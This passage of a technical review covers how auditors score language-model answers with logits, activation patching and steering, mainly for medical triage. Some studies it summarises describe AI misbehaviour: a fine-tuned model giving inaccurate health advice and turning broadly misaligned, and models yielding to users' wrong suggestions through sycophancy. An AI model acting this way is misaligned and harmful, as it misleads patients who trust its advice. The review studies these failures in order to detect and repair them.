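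Other results suggest that no length correction works everywhere. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that the better divisor, the number of tokens or the number of characters, depends on the dataset and on how the model was trained. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores still correlated with answer length after they were divided by the number of bytes.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI and division by length on models that read images. Each correction helped when the correct option was shorter and hurt when it was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. This is surprising because dividing by length raised the longer answer's score in the example above. An auditor should test a correction on both kinds of question before relying on it.

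The simplest solution is to compare answers of equal length. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which asks models about the numerical precision they run at, uses options such as "16-bit" that all have the same format and number of tokens. Where that isn't possible, an auditor can avoid comparing answers of very different lengths. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) uses the mean log-probability but never compares an option letter with a long written answer.

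The choice of correction affects patching results less than it affects the measured preference. PMI subtracts a fixed amount from each answer's score, so it shifts the clean, corrupted and patched margins equally and leaves normalised recovery unchanged. Dividing by length also leaves recovery unchanged if both answers have the same number of tokens, because the length cancels. If the lengths differ, dividing gives the two answers different weights and can change recovery, so the auditor should report recovery using both the sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities.

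### Generative Causal Mediation

Some behaviours have no obvious answer token. A refusal or an over-cautious reply, for example, may run to several paragraphs. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea of a sequence margin to such responses.

They started with two prompts that differ in one word, such as requests for instructions to plant a flower and to plant a bomb. The model wrote a response to each. The researchers then went back to the original prompt, replaced the output of one attention head with its value under the contrasting prompt, and calculated:

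effect of the head = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

Both probabilities come from the patched run on the original prompt. A head scores highly if patching it makes the refusal more probable relative to the gardening instructions, even though the prompt still mentions a flower. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched margin. That margin is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking, but it does mean the scores aren't shares, as normalised recovery values are.

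The study covered three tasks: making a model refuse, making it flatter the user less, and making it write in verse. Each task used 50 pairs of prompts. The study tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, from the SOLAR, OLMo and Qwen families.

To check the rankings, they changed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to push the model towards the desired behaviour, a technique known as steering. Another language model graded the responses. A response counted as a success only if it got full marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent.

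Averaged over all models, tasks and settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by activation patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with randomly chosen heads. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, also reached 40%. Choosing heads by switching them off to see which ones mattered gave only 26%, no better than random choice.

Patching chooses heads better than probes do, but not in every case. For writing in verse, one steering method succeeded 45% of the time in the Qwen model with heads chosen by probes and 20% with heads chosen by patching. Making the model less flattering was so easy that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, which makes success on that task weak evidence that the chosen heads were the right ones. On new datasets, success rates for this task fell to between 10% and 30%.

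These results suggest that whole responses contain enough signal to find influential heads. But refusal, flattery and verse affect the general character of a response, and the study did not test errors like a wrong dose, which may depend on a single number in an otherwise unchanged paragraph.

### Base and tuned models

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also scored whole responses, but patched between two models to find where further training had changed Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 80 response pairs from a human preference dataset, it calculated the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying activations from the tuned model into the original, one layer at a time, increased this margin most in the middle layers.

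The average effect at layer 9, about 160, is large enough to raise doubts. If this is a difference in natural log-probabilities, as the definition implies, the patch multiplied the odds by more than 10^69. Only a sum over many tokens could produce such a number, and a difference in length between the responses could contribute to it. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 2 and the rejected response was 80 tokens longer, the margin would rise by 160 without any change in preference.

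In Chaudhury's control experiment, patching in random activations had almost no effect, which counts against this explanation. Still, repeating the analysis with responses of equal length would show how much of the effect remains. A separate regression is also weaker support than it seems. Layer 8 stood out, but its coefficient was negative, so pairs with larger activation differences at that layer tended to have smaller effects.

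The same length problem could affect Generative Causal Mediation. If the original response has 200 tokens and the contrasting one has 100, a patch that lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05 raises the head's score by 5.0.

### Paired completions from a model trained on inaccurate health information

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used pairs of answers to the same prompt. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and, as a side effect, had begun to behave badly on other subjects. They chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions.

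They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. As in attribution patching, they used gradients to estimate each latent's contribution to a completion. At each token of the prompt, they multiplied the rate at which the completion's log-probability rises along the latent by how far the activation exceeds its average.

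They averaged this over the prompt and subtracted the value for the good completion from the value for the bad one. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the prompt activations are identical and only the rates differ. A latent gets a high score if it is unusually active in the prompt and favours the bad completion over the good one.

Because this is only a gradient estimate, the researchers tested the top 100 latents by steering and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. Comparing completions found more latents that changed the model's behaviour than simply choosing the 100 whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

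The strongest latent was related to tone and linked to words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased bad behaviour by 53%. It also ranked first in another experiment with 148 pairs on a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs. The latent may well help cause both problems, but an auditor who finds it still doesn't know where a wrong statement about a medicine comes from.

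The table compares the four studies that scored complete answers.

| Study | What changes between the runs | Source of the scored answers | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | a detail of the chart or prompt | fixed correct numbers | 500 per condition |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | one word of the prompt | the tested model | 50 per task |
| Chaudhury | the model, original or tuned | a dataset | 80 |
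| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | only the completion | the tested model | 35 and 148 |

### Unlikely answers and matters of style

The model may never write a fixed answer on its own. Suppose the two answers about chest pain have log-probabilities of −12 and −15. The margin of 3 makes the first answer about 20 times as likely as the second, but each has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. The model may open with sympathy or a question, and the advice that follows may not match the preference the margin suggests.

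Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model wrote itself, because attribution is meant to explain what caused them. The model must therefore produce both kinds of completion being compared. If a dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 conversations, collecting 35 examples would take about 350,000 conversations. Generative Causal Mediation avoids this by changing the prompt, but the contrasting response then answers a different request.

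Answers written by the model also differ in many ways unrelated to safety, and a few stylistic tokens can dominate the sum of log-probabilities. Suppose the correct answer is "Seek emergency care" and the incorrect one is "You can wait until Monday". A chatbot that usually addresses the user directly might give "Seek" a log-probability of −6.0 and "You" −1.0. If the remaining words add −0.5 and −3.5, the totals are −6.5 and −4.5. The margin is then −2.0 in favour of waiting, although the words after the first favour the correct answer by 3.0.

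Changing the correct answer to "You should seek emergency care" removes this difference. But the more closely an auditor matches two answers, the less they may resemble what the model would write. Nobody has yet found a way to match answers exactly while keeping their wording natural.

The same problem affects patching, since a component that only makes the model more apologetic could appear to make it more cautious. One check is to recalculate recovery using only the tokens that carry the advice, such as "emergency" and "Monday". If the effect disappears, the component probably affected only the style. Someone still has to decide which tokens carry the advice, and two clinicians may choose differently.

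## Does the score predict what the model writes?

If a reply starts with "Sure", the logit difference at that position compares "No" with "Yes", although the model probably won't write either word there. Researchers have tested how much this matters by letting models write their replies and comparing them with the scores.

### Comparisons from 2024

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared six chat models' first-token answers with their written replies on 414 multiple-choice survey questions about public issues. The first-token answer was the option with the highest probability at the start of the reply. A trained classifier identified the option given in the written reply. The two answers differed on 66.2% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

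Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but not all of it. The smaller Llama model refused to answer about half of the questions, and the first-token method can assign a model an opinion even when its written response is a refusal.

Comparing accuracy alone would have hidden most of the disagreement between the model's written answers and its first tokens. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the smaller Llama model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens, but the two disagreed on 51.4% of the questions.

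Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch between the first-token answer and the written answer, but adding an example to the prompt could make it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger gap in Gemma-7B, which usually began its responses by repeating the word "Answer:". Its MMLU accuracy was 30.2% when scored by first tokens and 50.8% when scored by written answers. The written answers also changed less when the researchers added typos or reordered the options. All these models are old, and the larger Llama models had fewer mismatches, so the exact rates don't apply to current systems.

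### Option mass

Checking every score against a written reply takes time. Low option mass is a warning sign available from the scoring run itself, because a model about to give a permitted answer must put a high probability on that answer's first token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the option mass was almost zero.

The prompt contained a short note about a text and a multiple-choice question on that text. The model had to estimate how many out of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly, and reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

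The researchers gave 120 such prompts to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most probable first token was an answer letter for 118 of them, and it was never the start of a permitted number. The median option mass was about 10^−15. In one example, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. It answered the quoted question before giving its forecast, but the scoring method assumes that the forecast comes first.

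Half of the notes were about an unrelated text, and a letter still came first in 58 of those 60 prompts, so the model wasn't simply copying an answer from the note. In a separate test on 64 questions, deleting the quoted instruction stopped letters from coming first in all three Qwen3 models. A medical auditor could cause the same problem by quoting an exam question and then asking whether a proposed answer is safe.

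Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and moved the scored position to the end of those words. This answer stem raised the median option mass above 0.5 in all nine models they tested. They regard a median below 0.5 as a failure because most of the probability then lies outside the permitted answers on at least half of the questions.

The stem also made the forecasts more informative. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUC rose from 0.4929 to 0.6152. The AUC is the probability that a question the reader got right receives a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The forecasts were still poor. Their average squared error was 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 50%.

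Many scoring methods hide a low option mass by renormalising, or dividing each option's probability by the option mass so that the results add up to 1. Suppose "No" has a probability of 60% and "Yes" 20%. Renormalising gives 75% and 25%, and the logit difference is 1.1. If the model were almost certain to start with "It", and the original probabilities were only 0.0006% and 0.0002%, the renormalised values and the logit difference would be the same.

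Low option mass doesn't always make a score useless. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's confidence in its answers. One of its methods shows a model its own answer and asks whether it is true, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The library reads the probability of the word "True", although the Qwen3 models usually start their reply with a label or a letter. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was less than one in ten million.

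The library's score was slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.473. Yet comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave 0.860, almost as good as the 0.868 achieved with an answer stem and the labels. But the forecasts were useless at their original position, even after renormalisation. An auditor who finds a low option mass therefore has to test the score against known outcomes before deciding whether to keep it.

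A high option mass can also mislead, because it counts only first tokens. One Llama model in the study sometimes began its response with "A" as the start of a phrase like "A clever question!" rather than as a choice of option A. When options share a first token, the mass can be high even though the score can't distinguish them.

### Option mass after a patch

A patch can lower the option mass even if it was high in both original runs. In the corrupted run of the amoxicillin example, "No" and "Yes" together had 65% of the probability. Suppose a patch lowers both of their logits to 9.0, while the other tokens keep their combined logit of 13.0. This counts as a recovery of 40%, but the option mass falls below 4%, so the model is now very unlikely to write either word.

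In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) guarded against this with a threshold. They patched models that were following rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted a patch as changing the answer only if "dog" and "cat" together still had at least 30% of the probability. As a control, they replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length, which counted as changing the answer in only about 2% of cases. Without the threshold, some damaged runs would also have counted.

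The choice of 30% is somewhat arbitrary, and a threshold can't detect every kind of damage. If the patch in the amoxicillin example had moved both logits to 13.5, recovery would again be 40% but the option mass would be 77%. The patch would pass, even though the model would now give the two answers equal probability.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Even if a model writes one of the permitted letters, it might give different advice in its own words. This possibility is central to a dispute about a Mount Sinai study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 short patient cases and tested each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and gender. They prompted ChatGPT Health to give a brief explanation, then a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now),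 then a confidence rating.

The study's under-triage rate of 51.6% means that ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to four emergency vignettes. The vignettes covered only worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The rate excludes 128 responses to textbook emergencies, such as strokes. All 128 were correct, and including them would lower the rate to 17%.

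A peer reviewer objected that people don't normally make the model choose a letter, and that it might hedge more in an open reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that a fixed format makes responses easier to compare. They argued that the true error rate is probably higher, because real patients give less complete information, but acknowledged that they had not tested any other prompt wording. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool.

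Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For two of the four formats, a language model rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a doctor checked the result. Two language-model judges converted the free-text replies into letter answers.

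| Wording of the vignette | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the emergencies. With the patient's wording, the judges scored every under-triaged free-text reply as C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the advice didn't fit any single letter: the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them.

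A smaller experiment with a different asthma case had given the opposite result. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

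The results from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues are good evidence that the under-triage rate depends on the format, but the format can't be the whole explanation for the original finding. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six models they tested correctly chose D in all 12 responses to the original prompt. ChatGPT Health, which they did not test themselves, chose C on that prompt and rated the case too low in 13 of its 16 versions.

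The replication also differs from the original study on what the right answer is. Three of the original researchers, all doctors, assigned the levels using clinical guidelines and agreed closely. The doctor who reviewed replies for the replication did not think the asthma cases necessarily required the emergency department. That is only one doctor's view, but 28 of the 33 errors depend on this judgement.

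Each format also produced a new reply, so a difference between two formats can come from different advice or from different scoring, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge. An audit that reads logits can overstate the urgency of a model's advice, because the model may strongly prefer the letter "D" but tell a patient in prose to be seen today.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared versions of the same vignette and found that the confidence rating did not predict whether the answer was right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

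### Looking for the format effect inside models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the 60 vignettes to study three open models. They put each vignette in two prompts with identical clinical text. One let the model answer in its own words, and the other added 50 to 60 tokens asking for a letter from A to D.

Compared with multiple choice, free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B. It lowered accuracy by 10.0 points in Gemma 3 12B and by 6.7 in Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. An auditor therefore can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

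The smallest model answered 14 vignettes correctly in free text but incorrectly in multiple choice, where it always chose B, a doctor's visit in the next few weeks, instead of C. The researchers then tried every other order of the four recommendations under the letters. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% for free text. Most of the gap between this model's multiple-choice and free-text accuracy therefore came from the original order. Reordering did not help the other two models.

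To see where the formats diverge, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find latents that respond to medical text. These latents were active while the models read the vignette, but in all 60 cases and all three models they were inactive at the last position of the multiple-choice prompt, where the model chooses its letter. The researchers also trained probes to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.95 on the vignette, but at the last position it fell to 0.871 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.836 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.525 in Qwen3-8B.

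Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues take this as evidence that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer. That is plausible, but some of the evidence follows from the experiment's design. The format instructions come after the vignette, so the activations on the vignette are the same in both prompts, whatever effect the format has later.

The probe results at the last position don't distinguish the formats either. In free text, the AUC was 0.879, 0.796 and 0.485, about as low as in multiple choice. In Qwen3-8B, the multiple-choice probe was close to chance, yet the model chose an acceptable letter for about three quarters of the vignettes. The information must have reached the answer in some way the probe didn't detect.

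The medical latents detect whether a text is about medicine, not how urgent a case is, so their inactivity is also less striking. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers used a second method, which describes activations in ordinary language. At the last position, its descriptions were mainly about the multiple-choice format, but all 60 mentioned medical content. So the model still had the medical information when it chose a letter.

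None of these measurements shows what causes the difference in accuracy. In the smallest model, switching off or strengthening latents linked to the format changed at most 2 of 60 answers. The researchers plan to try activation patching next.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor who reads the logits immediately after the question measures what the model would say without that reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They compared two ways of getting a direct answer: asking the model for only its final answer, or starting the answer for it and stopping it after 16 more tokens. A logit difference read after "Answer:" resembles the second method.

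Asking models to answer without showing their working often failed. On two mathematics benchmarks, 29 open models wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of their replies on average, and most of these longer replies contained reasoning. Even when the instruction said not to show any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the replies were still long. Long replies were also more likely on harder questions, so an immediate score may be least representative on those questions.

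The reasoning greatly improved accuracy. On the competition mathematics questions where models had written a long reply, that reply was correct 38.0% of the time. When the researchers forced an immediate answer to the same questions, 17.7% were correct. They also tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its reasoning mode off, and its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower when they forced an immediate answer than when they asked for one. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

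These large effects come from mathematics, where a model often needs several steps. On questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, prompting the models to reason step by step typically added less than one point. Medical questions probably vary in the same way, since some need only one fact, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and others need a calculation, such as adjusting a dose for weight and kidney function.

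*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's immediate answers to forecasting questions with its most common answers after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two later sets. The probabilities calculated from the logits almost perfectly matched how often the model gave each answer when forced to respond immediately, with a correlation of 0.982. The logits therefore measured the immediate answer accurately, but on about a third of the questions or more, the model would normally have given a different one.

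An auditor can also read the score at several points in the reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cuts the reasoning off partway, prompts the model for its final choice and converts the logits of A, B, C and D into probabilities. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how the predicted answer changes as the model writes. The auditor needs to check the wording of the forced-answer prompt and the option mass at each point, because a model interrupted mid-sentence may continue the sentence instead of choosing an option.

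Suppose the logit difference in the amoxicillin example is 0.4 before the reasoning, still 0.4 after the model restates the question, and 5.0 after it writes "Amoxicillin is a penicillin". The preference then depends largely on a sentence the model wrote itself. An audit that measured the logit difference only before the reasoning would report a weak preference, although the model would answer "No" quite reliably in use.

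Written reasoning also complicates patching. If the auditor keeps the reasoning text fixed and patches the word "penicillin" in the prompt, recovery may be low because the model can read the conclusion from its own text. The model may still have relied on the allergy when it wrote that reasoning. To include this effect, the auditor would have to apply the patch before the reasoning starts and let the model write a new version. The new text may vary in length and content between samples, so the auditor would need more than one run to measure the patch's effect.

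## Does the finding hold in another context?

A model may answer a question correctly in the auditor's prompt but wrongly in a longer conversation, and it may give different advice in free text than in multiple choice. The components that produce an answer can also change between contexts, sometimes while the answer stays the same, so an auditor has to test the answer and the components separately.

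### When the answer changes

A model can state a fact correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this with 16 open models and 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked five questions about each topic one at a time, then all five in a single request. Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The later questions may have been harder, so the fairest comparison for each position is the accuracy of the same questions asked alone.

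Mistakes also clustered. After three wrong facts in a row, accuracy on the next one was 24%, compared with 45% when the previous fact was not wrong. The researchers suggest that errors lead to more errors. But half of the topics came from rarely viewed pages, and a model that gets three facts wrong about an obscure topic would probably get others wrong regardless of its earlier mistakes.

Earlier turns of a conversation can also change an answer. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small chat models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or after 5 to 20 other turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". In one version, the earlier turns were designed to steer the model towards the wrong answer. Without earlier turns, Qwen2.5-7B scored highest, at 72%. As the misleading conversation got longer, Qwen made slightly more errors and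 said "I don't know" less often.

The other two models behaved differently. Phi-4-mini became more accurate as the conversation got longer, in all four kinds of conversation. DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of questions correctly at first but improved greatly after a series of procedural remarks unrelated to the question. The effect of conversation length therefore depends on the model and on what the earlier turns contain.

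Changing one word in the instructions can reverse some answers. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer exam questions as personas such as "a good student" or "a bad student". On average, the negative personas lowered the probability of the right answer by less than half a percentage point compared with the positive ones. They then used activation patching only on questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with another. Restoring the early feed-forward layers and the middle attention layers had the largest effect across ten pairs of personas.

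Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers build the meaning of the persona and the attention layers then use it. This is plausible, but the prompts in most pairs differed only in the persona word, so the earliest effect had to appear at that word. The average effect of a persona was also tiny, so the model was probably nearly undecided on the questions they selected. We may learn little from the patches about questions that the model answers firmly.

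### A medical model that follows a wrong hint

A confident wrong suggestion from a user is particularly dangerous in medicine. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) tested the medical model MedGemma-27B on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model answered each question with and without a sentence telling it that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong option was correct. In 135 cases (10.6%), it switched from the right answer to the suggested one.

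The researchers first looked for a few sparse-autoencoder latents that carried the hint. Switching off the latents that had changed the most repaired none of the 135 answers. They then tried steering, by subtracting a multiple of the average change that the hint made to the residual stream. Steering worked best at layer 29, where it repaired 21.9% of the answers and preserved 91.2% of the model's correct answers to the prompts without a hint.

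Splitting the questions into two groups by how the hint had changed the model's activations, and using a separate steering vector for each group, raised the repair rate to 29.2%. But the model then kept only 73% of the answers it had gotten right without a hint.

Leaving steering always on could easily do more harm than good. It repairs 21.9% of the affected answers, or about 2 in every 100 questions when users give such a hint, but it makes the model lose almost 9% of its correct answers when they don't. If the researchers measured that loss on the 135 questions that the hint could sway, the loss may be smaller on questions where the model is more certain. The repair rate may also be lower in practice, because the steering vectors were derived from the same questions used to test them.

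Subtracting the average change works best at layer 29, but this result does not show which heads bring the hint into the answer, or whether the same heads would respond to a different hint. The study tested only the claim about colleagues, although the dataset has six other kinds of misleading hint, such as a patient who is convinced of a diagnosis.

### Components that compensate for one another

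A component is harder to find in one context when other components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, can make up for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it on a larger scale, where removing one attention layer increased another layer's effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an alternative to the view that these other components are spares that switch on when something breaks. The researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement, instead of simply removing it. At each step, they measured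 how much later parts of the model contributed to the verdict.

For 68 of the 81 later parts, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line as the neurons' signal went from normal to neutral to reversed. In an invented example, a part might subtract 0.3 from the score in the clean run, add 0.2 when the signal is neutral, and add 0.7 when it is reversed. This part responds to the neurons in the same way throughout, and in the clean run it pushes the model away from the right answer. An auditor who compared only the clean and neutral runs would wrongly conclude that the part had started compensating for the change.

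Of these 68 parts, 52 pushed against the neurons in this way and 16 pushed with them. These numbers don't describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose parts that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity. The straight line also holds only between the normal and the reversed signal. Still, the finding gives auditors a reason to measure a component at more than two points.

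A component can even be expendable on one prompt of a minimal pair and necessary on the other. A small experiment from 2026 tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on a single pair of prompts. Each prompt listed four fruits, then repeated three of them, and the model had to name the missing one. The right answer was "Mango" for the clean prompt and "Orange" for the corrupted one. The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was 9.35 in the clean run and −10.72 in the corrupted run.

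Setting the attention output of layer 12 to zero preserved 92.6% of the clean score but moved the corrupted score to 0.08. The model's preference for "Orange" therefore depended on this layer, while its preference for "Mango" hardly did. Patching either of two heads in the layer recovered 17.2% of the gap, while patching both recovered 74.8%, so an auditor who tested heads only one at a time would have underestimated both. One pair of prompts can't show how common this is, but it shows that testing only one prompt of a pair is not enough.

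### Patching answers that changed after a harmless rewording

If a harmless change of wording makes an answer wrong, patching can test whether the error arises at one layer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 school mathematics problems and changed either the characters' names or how the numbers were written, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original but not the reworded version of 45.1% of the problems, compared with 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

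For 60 such failures in each model, the researchers copied activations from the original run into the reworded one at the positions that differed, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 answers in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's errors depend on a few layers, while the other two models' errors are spread across layers.

The zero for Qwen raises the same doubt as Marín's near-zero recoveries. If the two prompts' tokens lined up, restoring all the changed words in the earliest layers would nearly restore the original problem, so most answers should have recovered. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" changes the order of the tokens and may change their number, so the patches may have put activations in the wrong positions.

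The result for Llama may also be inflated. An answer counted as repaired if patching any of the model's 32 layers corrected it. When an answer depends on something as minor as a character's name, an arbitrary disturbance might sometimes correct it too. Zeroing the feed-forward output of a single layer, which restores nothing from the original run, repaired 46 of the 60 answers in Llama and 29 in Qwen. Patching from an unrelated problem would show how many of the 43 repairs depended on the content of the original.

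### The same heads with different prompts

The most direct test of a located component is to intervene on it again with new prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) did this for a study of how models choose between a learned fact and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with "Apple", which is true, or repeat "Google".

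The original study identified two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the repeated word. Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that making these heads attend five times as strongly to the false word greatly increases the number of true answers. They then changed the first word of the prompt, and in another version replaced the repeated sentence with a question. The table gives the share of true answers among those that were either the true or the false word.

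| Prompt | Before the intervention | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check", repeated sentence | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The intervention helped with every prompt, but by very different amounts. The 94.0% is also misleadingly high, because it leaves out about 1,400 of the 4,329 questions, which GPT-2 small answered with neither word after the intervention. Across all the questions, true answers rose only from 50% to 64%.

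The result also depended on the subject. With the original kind of prompt, the intervention made true answers more common than false ones only for cars, computers, and the internet and telecoms. Many prompts about cars and computers contain the answer, because product names like "Microsoft Office 2007" include the company's name. For law and government, GPT-2 small still mostly repeated the false statement.

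Dotsinski and colleagues looked for similar heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and newer model, and found few that stood out. Switching off one head that favoured the false word, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The model may spread this work over more heads, or the method of choosing heads may have missed the important ones because it measures only direct contributions to the logits.

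In the fair-lending study, one of the two GPT-2 heads, head 7 in layer 10, supported the right answer in one analysis and opposed it in another. Both heads also belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, where they lower the score of the correct name. The heads may be lowering the score of a word the model is about to repeat, which would account for much of this behaviour. This helps when the repeated word is false but hurts when it is right. An auditor who labelled these heads "supports the correct answer" could therefore be wrong on another prompt, even if the heads were still doing the same thing.

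A whole circuit found on one sentence can have the opposite effect on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched GPT-2 for a separate circuit for each sentence in a test of subject-verb agreement. For one sentence with the plural subject "teachers", patching the sentence's own circuit gave plural verbs an advantage of 0.072 in probability. Patching the circuit found for a sentence about senators gave −0.224, a clear preference for singular verbs. The "teachers" circuit transferred fairly well to the sentence about senators, giving an advantage of 0.257, compared with 0.336 for that sentence's own circuit. The paper presents this pair as an example of failure, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

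### How choosing one template limits the claim

The choice of examples can limit a finding before researchers patch anything. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. Each prompt contained a question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and one short document that either stated the answer or was irrelevant. The score was the logit of a citation's opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop.

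Van Dort and Heuss patched only examples with the same sentence structure. They also required the model to clearly prefer a citation after the relevant document and a full stop after the irrelevant one. This keeps the tokens aligned and makes normalised recovery reliable, but it leaves out every case where the model was undecided or cited incorrectly. The results therefore apply to clear decisions about one kind of short factual question.

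Within these limits, citing was easier to disrupt than to bring about. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, whereas restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that several conditions must hold at once before the model cites. The token for "Uganda" in the question also strongly affected citing, although the question was identical in both prompts. They infer that the model partly relies on whether the name also occurs in the document. If so, a citation may not show that the model used the source, because the model may only have matched a name.

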